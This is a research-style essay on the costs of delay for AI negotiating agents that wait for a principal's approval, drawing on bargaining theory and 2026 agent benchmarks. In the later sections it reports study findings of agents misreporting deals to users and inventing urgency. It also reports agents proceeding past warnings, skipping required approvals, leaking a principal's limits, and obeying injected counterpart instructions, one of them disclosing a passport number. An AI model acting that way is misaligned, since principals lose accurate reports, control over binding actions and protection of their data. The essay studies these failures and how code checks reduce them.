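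The formula also assumes that the buyer will use the option when the market moves in her favour, but this buyer's answer depends on her own customer. The seller's main risk is that he turns away another buyer and then loses this sale too. In the slower market, there is a 45% chance that another buyer turns up during the six hours and a 30% chance that the principal then says no, so the chance of both is about 14%. He would then wait another ten hours on average for the next buyer. If that delay costs him $50, the hold costs him about $7 on average, while it is worth up to $630 to the buyer.

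A wide range of fees would therefore suit them both. But the seller doesn't know why she wants to wait. She could be showing his price to other dealers to get a lower one, and a seller who suspects this will ask for a higher fee.

### Why the average delay misleads

A firm may overlook long delays if it looks only at its negotiating agent's median or mean response time. Suppose the agent settles 95% of deals by itself in 5 seconds, and the other 5% wait 4 hours for a person. The median response time is 5 seconds and the mean is about 12 minutes, although no deal takes close to 12 minutes.

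Either figure gives a poor estimate of how many deals the firm loses:

| Delay assumed | Deals lost at 10% an hour | Deals lost at 50% an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds for every deal (median) | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 12 minutes for every deal (mean) | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 seconds for 95%, 4 hours for 5% | 1.7% | 4.4% |

The median wait leaves out the slow cases, and the mean wait overstates the loss because a deal can be lost only once. In the faster market, most deals that wait for a person are gone after two hours, so few more are lost in the third and fourth.

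The number of lost deals can also understate the loss. Mandates usually send the larger deals to a person, so the slow 5% are likely to be worth more than the rest. If each is worth ten times as much, they make up 34% of the total value. The firm then loses 11% of its business by value in the slower market and 30% in the faster one, though the median response time is 5 seconds in both.

Making the agent faster would change almost nothing. If people answered in one hour instead of four, the share of deals lost would fall to 0.5% in the slower market and 2.0% in the faster one. If the agent referred half as many deals and people still took four hours, the share would fall to 0.8% and 2.2%.

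Real systems can also resolve some cases much faster than others. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Manual checks had taken several days, and the agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day. If those cases took an hour and the rest still took three days, the remaining fifth would account for about 95% of applicants' total waiting time. Those applicants are also the most likely to give up or borrow from someone else.

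### Markets too fast for a person

In some markets, deals happen too fast for a person to approve each one. When someone opens a web page, an advertising exchange may ask dozens of companies what they would pay to show that person an advertisement there. Under OpenRTB, the protocol that IAB Tech Lab publishes for these auctions, the request can include a maximum response time, commonly around 100 milliseconds. Later bids are not counted because the page has loaded without them. People make their decisions beforehand, when they set budgets and maximum bids and choose the advertisements.

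IAB Tech Lab's seller agent, described earlier, gives a publisher's employee 24 hours to approve a deal, which is 864,000 times as long as the auction's 100 milliseconds. Advertising space sold by auction disappears when the page loads. The advertisements in a negotiated deal usually start running days or weeks later, so the space isn't lost while the agent waits for approval.

Stock exchanges are faster still. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studies races in which several firms try to trade on or cancel the same stale price at almost the same moment. These races are a practical example of Copeland and Galai's free option. When news changes what a share is worth, the dealer who posted the old price tries to withdraw it before someone else takes it.

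Ordinary trading records show only the firm that won a race. The three economists obtained messages from the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts, so they could also see the losers. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

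The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a share price can change). Together, races cost investors about 0.5 basis points (0.005%) of the value they traded, or roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. On an $18,000 purchase, that would be 90 cents. The total is large because trading volume is large, so a firm that trades rarely would lose little by being slow.

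Both markets are very different from bargaining over a van, because the goods are standardised, many bidders want the same thing at once, and nobody discusses terms. A language model also takes seconds to write a message. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played a bargaining game in 60-second turns with help from an AI adviser. The researchers rejected a more capable model because it took over 40 seconds to respond, and the one they chose still took 10.55 seconds on average. They report that the time pressure led players to make quick moves of their own instead of following the adviser's suggestions. A response window that is too short can therefore lead to a worse decision even when the answer arrives in time.

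### Whether agents take the first offer

Negotiations could become races if agents accept the first workable offer they get. A seller's agent that does this would sell the van to the first buyer who makes a workable bid, so a buyer whose agent has to wait for approval would lose to one whose agent can bid without it.

The main evidence for this comes from *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft. Each customer has an agent that looks for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. One customer wants crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with the businesses' agents, and pays for one of the priced proposals they send. An order is worth nothing to her unless it meets all her requirements, and the cheapest order that does is best.

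The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller open models. In the results that Bansal and colleagues highlight, agents took the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. That range is too high for at least one of their own cases. GPT-4.1 took the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third's 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold difference.

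It's less clear that customers lose by this. To test whether the order of search results mattered, the researchers used three identical businesses. If the proposals in the other test also came from identical businesses, an agent had no reason to wait for the second one. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got a list of the three best matches, they came close to the best possible result and did better than a random choice among suitable businesses, so they must have paid some attention to price.

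In another experiment, when agents got a hundred search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them. The market was synthetic and static, so businesses could not learn to respond faster and customers' agents could not learn to wait.

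Those models are now old, and it is unclear from newer tests whether the effect has gone. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between New York hotels and showed each set of options in both orders. Five small open-weight models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to what the listings contained, though some still favoured one position.

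Kireyev treats this as a check for the same kind of bias, but the hotels all appear at once, so an agent never has to decide whether to wait for another offer. Bansal and colleagues had already found that the order of search results made little difference to the leading models, but that the order in which proposals arrived made a large difference. PriceBench supports the finding about search results but doesn't test the one about proposals.

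Other tests of position had mixed results. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small GPT-5.4 models chose between identical tools, and the first-listed tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, while Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards options that come first.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying results for recent models. The researchers built nine online shops and ran each with and without common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and late-appearing fees. In the hardest version, the agent had to find the best of 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning effort, found it 90% of the time without the sales techniques. With them, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time buying an acceptable product from the first page. In a smaller shop, purchases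 of one inferior product rose from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts after the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top.

So a recent model can still stop at the first acceptable option, although in this test the shop controlled what came first and nobody had to be quick. When Li and colleagues made the agent commit to its user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the hardest version rose from 0% to 80%. Similarly, requiring the van seller's agent to collect bids until, say, six o'clock before choosing one would remove most of the advantage of bidding first.

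Two tests come closer to negotiation. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller's agent a limited number of messages to divide among several buyers. Leading models tended to focus on an early high bid instead of finding out who could pay more. But all the buyers made their opening offers before the seller replied, so a high bidder gained nothing by being fast. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents posted prices to buy and sell. The agents the researchers call GPT Large mostly waited until the gap between buying and selling prices had almost closed, even when they could already have traded at a profit, while Gemini Large agents traded at gaps of about $0.50. A slow principal would be a greater risk for a buyer facing a counterpart like Gemini Large than for one facing a counterpart like GPT Large.

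### Markets that can wait

A lot of bargaining happens in markets where people have days to answer. eBay's Best Offer feature, for example, lets a buyer propose less than the listed price. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 25 million such listings. The seller had 48 hours to accept, decline or make a counteroffer, and an unanswered offer expired, so the rule was default-reject. With that limit, the van buyer would have time to answer after her six-hour flight.

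The buyer's offer on eBay is binding if the seller accepts it, so the seller gets a free two-day option to sell at that price, of the kind Copeland and Galai described. With a volatility of 2% a day, the option would be worth about 1.1% of the price. Sellers who don't want to answer each offer can set prices at which eBay accepts or declines automatically.

The popularity of the feature suggests that many people buying and selling ordinary goods will put up with a slow answer, but it doesn't show that slow answers are harmless. While a seller thinks, another buyer may pay the full price, and a buyer who has waited two days for nothing may not make a second offer. The data include the times of offers and responses, so researchers could compare how often negotiations fail after fast and slow replies.

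Firms that use AI agents can often wait for a response as well. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 53 deployed or pilot systems with data on response time, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Only 5 of the 20 teams needed real-time responses, including some that built voice agents. Some of the others processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

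These figures cover how long the agent may take, not how long a deal can wait for a person. Much of the work is also internal. One agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, and another helps engineers sort out faults. If such an agent takes ten minutes, it still finishes sooner than a person would, and no rival can take the work away, as one could take a deal from an agent bargaining with outsiders.

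Zhang and Li (2026), in *AllPath*, report how long a person took to answer an AI agent. AllPath is a trading agent that Zhang has run since August 2026 on a practice account with real prices but no real money. After the market closes, the agent reviews the day and proposes changes to its own trading rules. For the first two and a half weeks, each change needed Zhang's approval. The six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours and ranged from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, which included a weekend. Zhang then let changes take effect after automatic checks alone, and over the next five weeks 56 changes went through in about two minutes each.

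Human approval delayed a nightly process until the next morning, which Zhang and Li consider acceptable for changes of this kind. The software applies the trading rules only while the market is open, so a change approved before the opening bell is as useful as one approved at midnight. The same delays would be harmful in the van example. At a loss rate of 10% an hour, the van has a 41% chance of still being available after 8.8 hours and almost no chance after 80.7.

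The wait was also useful. Zhang rejected two of the six proposals, both of which would have had the agent buy near the current price after a rise. Once the agent no longer needed approval, it added 19 new rules, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Removing a rule doesn't prove it was bad, and this is one person's experience with pretend money. Still, some of the time saved by not waiting for approval went into reversing changes later. A buyer can't reverse the purchase of a van unless she has an undo window.

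### What makes delay expensive

The number of rivals matters most in these cases. In a share race, several firms want the same thing at once and only one can have it. If nobody else wants the van this afternoon, the principal can wait until tonight to answer. The agent could therefore learn more by asking how many people have come to see the van than by asking whether the seller is in a hurry, though the seller has a reason to exaggerate either.

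Delay is also expensive when the thing for sale must be sold by a certain time. An advertising space is worthless once the page has loaded, and so is tonight's hotel room tomorrow, whereas the van will be worth about the same next week.

Price movements matter mainly when one side is bound to a price and the other is not. A share dealer can lose money every second his price is out of date, while the van's seller loses very little if the market moves for a day. The seller will still mind waiting if he thinks the buyer is using his offer to bargain with someone else.

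Delay can be risky even in a slow market, depending on how the seller's agent handles bids. If it takes the first acceptable bid, a buyer who waits may lose the sale to a faster one. If it collects bids until a fixed time, the buyer can wait safely until then. A buyer's agent should find out early which method the seller's agent uses, for example by asking when the seller intends to decide.

No study described here measures how often counterparts leave while a language-model negotiator waits for its principal. In Liu's tests with price limits, described earlier, the simulated principal always answers, and each answer counts as one turn. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents took 2.98 rounds to reach a deal when theory predicted 1.25, partly because they kept haggling over price after settling the quantity. The agents therefore cause some delay themselves, but a round has no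 fixed length in minutes, so this result doesn't show how much harm the delay does.

The rates of 10% and 50% an hour used for the van are therefore assumptions. Firms could replace them with measured rates if they recorded when the agent asked, when the principal answered and whether the offer was still open. They would have to include lost deals, which are easy to miss because they produce no invoice. For the same reason, researchers could not see the stock-exchange races until they obtained the failed messages.

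An experiment would be more reliable, because the deals that wait longest in practice may be unusual. A firm could delay its reply by six hours in a random sample of small purchases and count how many offers were still open. With a hundred purchases, it could estimate the probability that an offer lasts six hours to within about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish the 55% assumed for the slower van market from the 36% below which the agent should stop waiting and buy.

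## How well agents act without the principal's answer

A firm that measures how long offers last knows what it loses when its agent waits, but it also needs to know what it loses when the agent acts alone. The van calculations mostly assumed that an agent acting alone follows its instructions exactly. Tests from 2026 show how often language models fail to do this, though hardly any of the tests involve a principal who doesn't answer.

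### Bargaining with and without a user

Pan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of agents with and without a principal to consult. In their negotiation games, an agent can privately consult its principal, whom they call the user. They ran seven games with eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and three versions of Qwen. Each model played each game 100 times without a user and 100 times with one, for a total of 11,200 runs. The same model negotiated for both sides, and only one side had a user. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, so no people took part.

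Agents with a user got payouts that were 13.7% higher on average, but the gain varied widely between games:

| Game | What the agents negotiate | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-Sell | Price of one item | +35.8% |
| Ultimatum | Division of $100 | +25.9% |
| Service Contract | Engineer's hourly rate and contract term | +19.2% |
| Bike Sale | Price of a used bicycle | +12.4% |
| Car Sale | Price of a used car | +1.4% |
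| CaSiNo | Division of camping supplies | +1.0% (could be chance) |
| Deal or No Deal | Division of books, hats and balls | −0.7% (could be chance) |

Users helped in the games about money, where a firmer negotiator can take more from the other side. They made no clear difference in the last two games, where the sides value the items differently, so an agent also has to find trades that suit both.

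The average gain from having a user also varied by model, from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, though Sonnet 5's gain could be chance. In the contract game, Haiku did 37.9% better with a user, but Sonnet 5 did 22.9% worse.

The percentages are hard to compare across games because Pan and colleagues measure each payout against the highest average payout in that game. For the car, they count the whole sale price as the seller's payout, so 1.4% is roughly $200 on a car listed at $15,000, with a margin of error almost as large. For the bicycle, they count only what the seller gets above $650, so 12.4% is about $12 at most.

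The car game is the closest to the van purchase. A gain of $200 is well below the $630 that the van's buyer loses on average when her agent waits six hours in the slower market. If the agent already has all the facts it needs, it shouldn't keep a deal open just to get her advice on bargaining.

Some of the gain would also be lost in a real market. Agents with a user averaged 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 without one, and conceded in smaller steps. The games have no rival buyers, so agents could haggle for longer without risking the sale. A real van seller might have sold to someone else by the fourth offer.

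Agents with a user also presented the user's flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of runs, up from 2.92%. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterpart it was "non-negotiable". An agent that does this could lose a deal its principal would have accepted.

### What the agent knows before it starts

Pan and colleagues also tested less involved users. The opening-only user gives instructions before the negotiation, then answers every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approves any deal. The passive user sends a fixed first message and then answers every question this way.

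| Condition | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive user | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |
| Opening-only user | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive user | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| No user | Baseline | Cannot occur | 2.6% |

The prompts in the appendix show that the agents without a user had the full preferences from the beginning. A seller's agent, for example, knew that the item had cost 40 to make. The passive user's first message contained the same information. Neither agent was missing a fact that only its principal knew, whereas the van buyer's agent is, so the result for the passive user doesn't show that an agent in her agent's position would do just as well without an answer. To test that, the researchers would have had to withhold something important from the agent and then leave its questions unanswered.

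The agents without a user knew as much about the preferences as anyone, so the interactive users can't have helped just by supplying them. In a follow-up with four of the models, agents with an interactive user gained 24.2% when the preferences were also in their prompts and 24.0% when they had to ask the user for them.

Advice on how to bargain seems to explain the gain better. One user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, told its agent to open with a strong but negotiable demand and to give up water before food or firewood. Terra may be a better negotiator than some of the agents it advised. When Claude Sonnet 5 played the user instead, the gain fell from 24.9% to 10.8% in Ultimatum and rose from 14.8% to 19.8% in the bicycle game. A person who rarely bargains might give worse advice than either model.

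These results moderately support consulting early and then acting alone. The opening conversation produced about half of the full gain in the main experiment and more than three quarters in the follow-up (18.6 of 24.0 points). The woman buying the van can have that conversation with her agent before she boards. If the gain comes from advice, a second model could supply some of it during the flight, but it would have no information about whether her customer had renewed.

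Anthropic's Project Deal, described earlier, was a similar arrangement with real people. Its agents briefly interviewed the employees and then traded alone. They closed many deals, but these averaged only about $22.

According to Liu, Project Deal also found that the model's quality affected prices, but that users didn't notice the difference. A principal can therefore be content with an agent that bargains badly. To judge whether her agent bargains well without her, she would have to compare its prices with those of similar sales.

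### What agents tell their users

The misconduct toward users consisted mostly of false reports. In 13.0% of runs with an interactive user, the agent misdescribed the negotiation or left out an important alternative. In 3.3% it claimed to have done something it hadn't, and in 2.5% it pressured the user with invented urgency. None of this was associated with better payouts.

Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs included such misconduct, compared with 1.6% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. Without Haiku, the average falls from 14.3% to about 9%. Pan and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify the misconduct. Its judgments agreed fairly well with one researcher's labels for only 20 runs.

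The agent mentioned earlier that threatened to finalise a deal within two minutes still had 36 of the game's 40 permitted moves left. The user approved, and the software then asked for consent again, as it did for every deal, so the agent couldn't have carried out its threat. Under default-accept, an agent able to set its own response window could have done so.

Agents with a passive user misbehaved less often, but a rate of 8.6% is still high when the user approves everything. One of these agents promised its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the counterpart's proposal instead, and blamed "the system" for finalising it.

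When Pan and colleagues removed the final request for consent in the follow-up, misconduct toward users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, and payouts hardly changed. The agent describes the deal when it asks for consent, so removing the request gives it one less chance to describe the deal falsely but doesn't make it more honest. An agent that acts alone still has to report to its principal eventually, and the runs without a user didn't include a report.

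Two of the published transcripts show what software can do about this. In one, an agent told its user that an offer included two hats and a ball, when it included only the hats. The user agreed at first, but refused after the software attached the actual terms to the request for consent.

In the second, a user told its agent to counter at $42 and to accept $43 only if the counterpart wouldn't move. The agent accepted $43 immediately and reported that the counterpart had "held firm". The attached price was correct, so the user approved the deal without learning that the agent had skipped the counteroffer.

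This matters for an undo window, because the principal will rely on the notice she reads when she lands to decide whether to cancel. Her software should copy the price and terms into that notice directly from the agreement. The notice should also include the seller's messages, though she may not read them. When Pan and colleagues let users see the whole negotiation, misconduct toward those users didn't fall.

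### Whether agents stop when they should

An agent acting alone also has to notice when its instructions no longer fit the situation. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but the other differs in one detail that makes it wrong to proceed, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

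An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random has an expected score of at most 25%. Software generated the tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. The average was 45.7%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped in only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped.

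Models did worst when two pieces of evidence disagreed, with an average score of 28%. In one of these tasks, a file's own data gave its version as 2024, while the official register listed the approved version as 2025. Contradictory instructions were the next hardest, at 33%. Models did best, at 67%, when they lacked a tool for the job.

The van buyer's agent could easily face the hardest case. If it searches her records for signs of the renewal, it may find a friendly email from the customer and an unsigned contract. It should then treat the renewal as uncertain, but many of the models would probably rely on one document and carry on.

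The models refused about as often when a task called for an action that would change something (63.0%) as when it called only for a report (62.0%). In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared during the task, the agent had seen it in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low.

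In 17.8% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent took no harmful action but didn't say it was stopping. A negotiating agent that did this would lose the van without telling its principal there was a decision to make. In another 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused.

To get a rough idea of the cost, suppose the buyer tells her agent to look in her records and buy only if the customer has renewed. With average scores, the agent would buy in 80.6% of the cases where it should and in 40.9% of those where it shouldn't. Her instruction would then be worth

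0.7 × 0.806 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 0.409 × 3,000 = $760,

instead of $1,400. If the runs in which the agent quietly did nothing count as stopping, the figure is about $930. Holding for six hours is worth about $770 in the slower market, so an average agent would do about as well by acting alone as by waiting, or somewhat better. In the faster market, where holding is worth $70, it should clearly act.

A single score can also hide a difference that matters to the principal. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and stopped in 65.4% of those where it should have stopped. Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and stopped in 79.0%. By the same calculation, Gemini would be the better choice for the van, but Opus would be better if a wrong purchase cost more than about $4,800.

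The tests don't involve bargaining, and each model attempted each task only once. A request for clarification also counts as a correct response, so the tests don't show what an agent does when nobody replies to its request. Liu and colleagues found that newer models don't always do better. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping, by 13 and 22 percentage points, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse at stopping, though better at completing tasks. A firm that upgrades its agent should therefore test it again before leaving it to act alone.

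### Whether agents keep to their limits

An agent should find it easier to know when to stop if its principal has written down a numerical limit. Liu's price-limit tests, described earlier, cover this case for 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models include several sizes of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, GLM-4.7-Flash and three others. Liu tested none of the leading commercial models and turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so the results may understate how well the best agents in use perform.

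Each of the 17 models negotiated 1,435 times, over matters such as medical bills, rent and used goods. Fifteen accepted terms beyond the hard limit in at most 6% of their negotiations, but the smallest model did so in 26%.

In 2% to 23% of negotiations, models accepted an offer that needed the principal's approval, or shared a protected document, without getting that approval. Fifteen of the models did this more often than they broke the hard limit. An agent that would never pay more than $20,000 for the van might still buy it for $18,000 without asking, even if that price needed approval.

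Liu's simulated principal always replied, so the agents had little reason to avoid asking. Liu compares the benchmark with five similar ones, including *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which buyer and seller agents trade in consumer markets. None of the five lets an agent ask its principal for consent, and none changes the agent's mandate during the negotiation.

In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn, and 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. If the van's buyer lowered her maximum in a last message from the departure gate, she couldn't be sure the agent would apply it. Her software should overwrite the old figure instead of adding the new one to the conversation.

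False deadlines and invented policies had almost no effect on how often agents breached their duties. Instructions hidden in the counterpart's messages raised the rate by 16 percentage points. In one case, an agent sent a customer's passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance check that required AI agents to confirm the customer's identity.

Training may explain part of this. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, argue that developers mostly train and test agents to help the person they are talking to. But a negotiator has to protect its principal from that person. The problem already affects consumers, since voice agents in the Qwen app and Honor's YOYO assistant call restaurants and make appointments for people.

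### Checks outside the model

Liu also tried three ways to make one model, Qwen3.5-9B, more reliable: a checklist of an agent's duties to go through before each step, a long set of loyalty instructions from Li and Shi's benchmark, and ordinary code that checked binding steps before they took effect. A negotiation counted as a full success if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking a limit, skipping an approval or disclosing confidential information.

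| Set-up | Skipped a required approval | Disclosed something confidential | Reached a deal | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 12% | 54% | 59% | 30% |
| Checklist | 8% | 49% | 55% | 30% |
| Loyalty instructions | 3% | 35% | 26% | 23% |
| Code check | 2% | 57% | 54% | 33% |

The loyalty instructions prevented nearly as many unauthorised steps as the code check, but with them the agent closed fewer than half as many deals. With the code check, the agent lost few deals and made no agreements beyond the hard limit. This is good evidence for enforcing prices and approvals in code, although it comes from a single small model. The AgentAbstain results also support this, since the larger models often continued after seeing a warning.

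Suppose the agent buys the van without asking 12% of the time. Because the customer fails to renew in 30% of cases, the buyer would end up with a van she can't use about 3.6% of the time. If the agent bought without asking only 2% of the time, that would fall to 0.6%. The check would still be worth having with a much better model, because it costs almost nothing to run and the loss is $3,000.

But code can check only what someone has turned into a rule. The buyer could require a signed renewal of the delivery contract to be in a particular folder before the agent may buy the van. If the customer had renewed by phone, the agent would then miss the chance to buy it.

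The code check also didn't stop the model from giving away secrets, because the check didn't read the messages. In 16 of the 17 models, the agent told the counterpart its principal's limit more often than it broke that limit. To measure the harm, Liu took a rule-based agent that obtained 70% of the available gain and added one sentence stating its limit. The gain fell to zero, because Liu had programmed the counterpart to offer exactly that limit. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to exploit such a disclosure, so a principal would usually lose less when the counterpart is also an AI agent.

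## Who gains when the counterpart knows the default

In Liu's tests, a counterpart that learned the principal's limit offered exactly that limit. Knowing the default rule also helps a counterpart, because a seller who knows it can work out what he gets if the buyer never answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the customer has renewed the delivery contract and both sides know it. The van is then worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would take $16,000.

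### What each side has without a deal

The usual starting point is the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), it predicts an equal split of the gains when neither side is better placed than the other without a deal. In Nash's solution, the price P maximises the product of what the two sides gain over the disagreement point:

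(20,000 − P − b) × (P − 16,000 − s).

The price is P = 18,000 + (s − b)/2, where b is what the buyer has if there is no deal and s is what the seller has in that case beyond the van itself. If b and s are both zero, the buyer and seller split the $4,000 gain evenly at a price of $18,000.

Suppose that silence ends the deal and costs the buyer $1,000, perhaps because she has to rent a van for her first deliveries. Then b is −1,000 and the price rises to $18,500. If silence costs the seller $1,000 instead, perhaps because he has turned away another customer, the price falls to $17,500. The price changes even if nobody is silent, because both sides can see what silence would cost and bargain accordingly.

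A deposit that the seller keeps if the buyer doesn't answer also raises the predicted price. If the deposit is $200, her silence costs her $200 and gives him $200, and the predicted price goes up to $18,200. Her agent should therefore settle the price before it pays a deposit.

A good fallback protects the principal only if her agent turns down anything worse. *PieArena* (2026) defines a party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, as the most valuable option it has outside the talks. Some models accept deals worth less than this. In the multi-party negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the rate of agreements worse than a party's fallback was 67.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning and 14.7% with it. For Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning reduced the rate from 45.9% to zero. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, older and smaller models accepted contracts that lost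 money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did.

### Patience and slow answers

Nash's solution has no clock in it. Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 does. The two sides take turns to propose a split, and each round of delay shrinks what a deal is worth to them. If a round leaves the buyer with a fraction δb of the value and the seller with δs, a seller who proposes first gets this share of the gain:

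(1 − δb) / (1 − δb × δs).

With both fractions at 0.9, the seller gets about 53% of the $4,000 and the price is $18,105. If the buyer is less patient and her fraction is 0.7, he gets 81% and the price is $19,243. They still agree in the first round. She accepts the higher price because she would lose more than he would by turning it down.

In this model, slow replies can hurt even a patient principal. Suppose an hour of delay costs both sides the same small percentage, but the buyer needs three hours to make a counteroffer and the seller needs one. Her share of the gain is then close to a quarter, which is the seller's response time divided by the sum of both response times. She gains $1,000 and pays $19,000. The seller can offer her less because, if she rejects his offer, she has to wait three hours to make her own.

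The agent can remove most of this disadvantage if it may refuse offers and make counteroffers without consulting its principal, and needs her approval only for the final terms. The wait for approval then follows every agreement, no matter who proposed it, and makes the deal worth a little less to both sides. An agent that has to ask before every counteroffer gives the seller a real advantage.

Language models respond strongly to stated patience. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargained over a supply contract under four combinations of patience, and the researchers told each agent both sides' patience figures. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that came from the factors they varied. The researchers point out that a principal can put any patience figure in the prompt, whatever delay really costs her.

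So the van's buyer could tell her agent to bargain as if it had all week. But the experiment gave each agent the other's figure as a fact, whereas a real seller would have to judge from the agent's behaviour whether it really had that long. If the bargaining then takes longer, the delay also harms the buyer, however patient her agent pretends to be.

### A bad fallback and a final offer

Political science has the closest evidence on what happens when one side makes the proposal and the other side's silence or refusal has a known result. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes on public budgets. An official, called the setter, proposes an amount and wants it to be as large as possible. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback fixed by law.

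Suppose a typical voter would like to spend $1,000 per pupil, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $800, she will accept anything up to $1,200. If it is $400, she will accept up to $1,600, and if the schools get nothing, up to $2,000. The setter asks for the most she will accept, so a lower fallback leads to higher spending. Once the fallback reaches $1,000, the setter can't get her to agree to any increase.

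In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition. Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that most voters can be better off if the setter may impose some tax without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. That tax pays for a basic service, so the setter can no longer threaten voters with no service.

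In the model, a setter who knows what the voters want makes the only proposal, and they vote once. A van buyer with three other sellers to choose from is in a much better position than these voters.

Oregon's school districts came close to the model. State law let each district raise an amount based on its 1916 spending, plus 6% a year, and anything above that needed a vote. In many districts the amount was zero. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) covers 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. The first proposal passed in 69 of them, 25 needed a second vote, 13 a third and 4 a fourth. In some districts, voters turned down the budget and the schools closed for several months.

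Ladha and colleagues estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts with fallbacks just below that figure proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, with a plausible range of about 4% to 25% based on the standard error. At the average proposal of $957 per pupil, 14.3% is about $137 per pupil.

Above the threshold, a 10% higher fallback went with proposals about 1.8% higher, whereas the simple model predicts lower ones. (The theory allows either result when the proposer is unsure who will vote.) The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the proposer gains a lot when the fallback is a disaster for the other side. A restaurant with no wine supplier is in roughly the position of a district with closed schools, unlike a buyer who misses one of several vans.

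The voters' beliefs about the fallback mattered as much as the fallback itself. The state also gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, enough to put nearly all of them above the threshold. But the voters behaved as if they had overlooked about 97% of it, so many of them voted as if a refusal would close the schools. A seller could likewise get a better price from a principal or an agent that wrongly thinks no other van is available.

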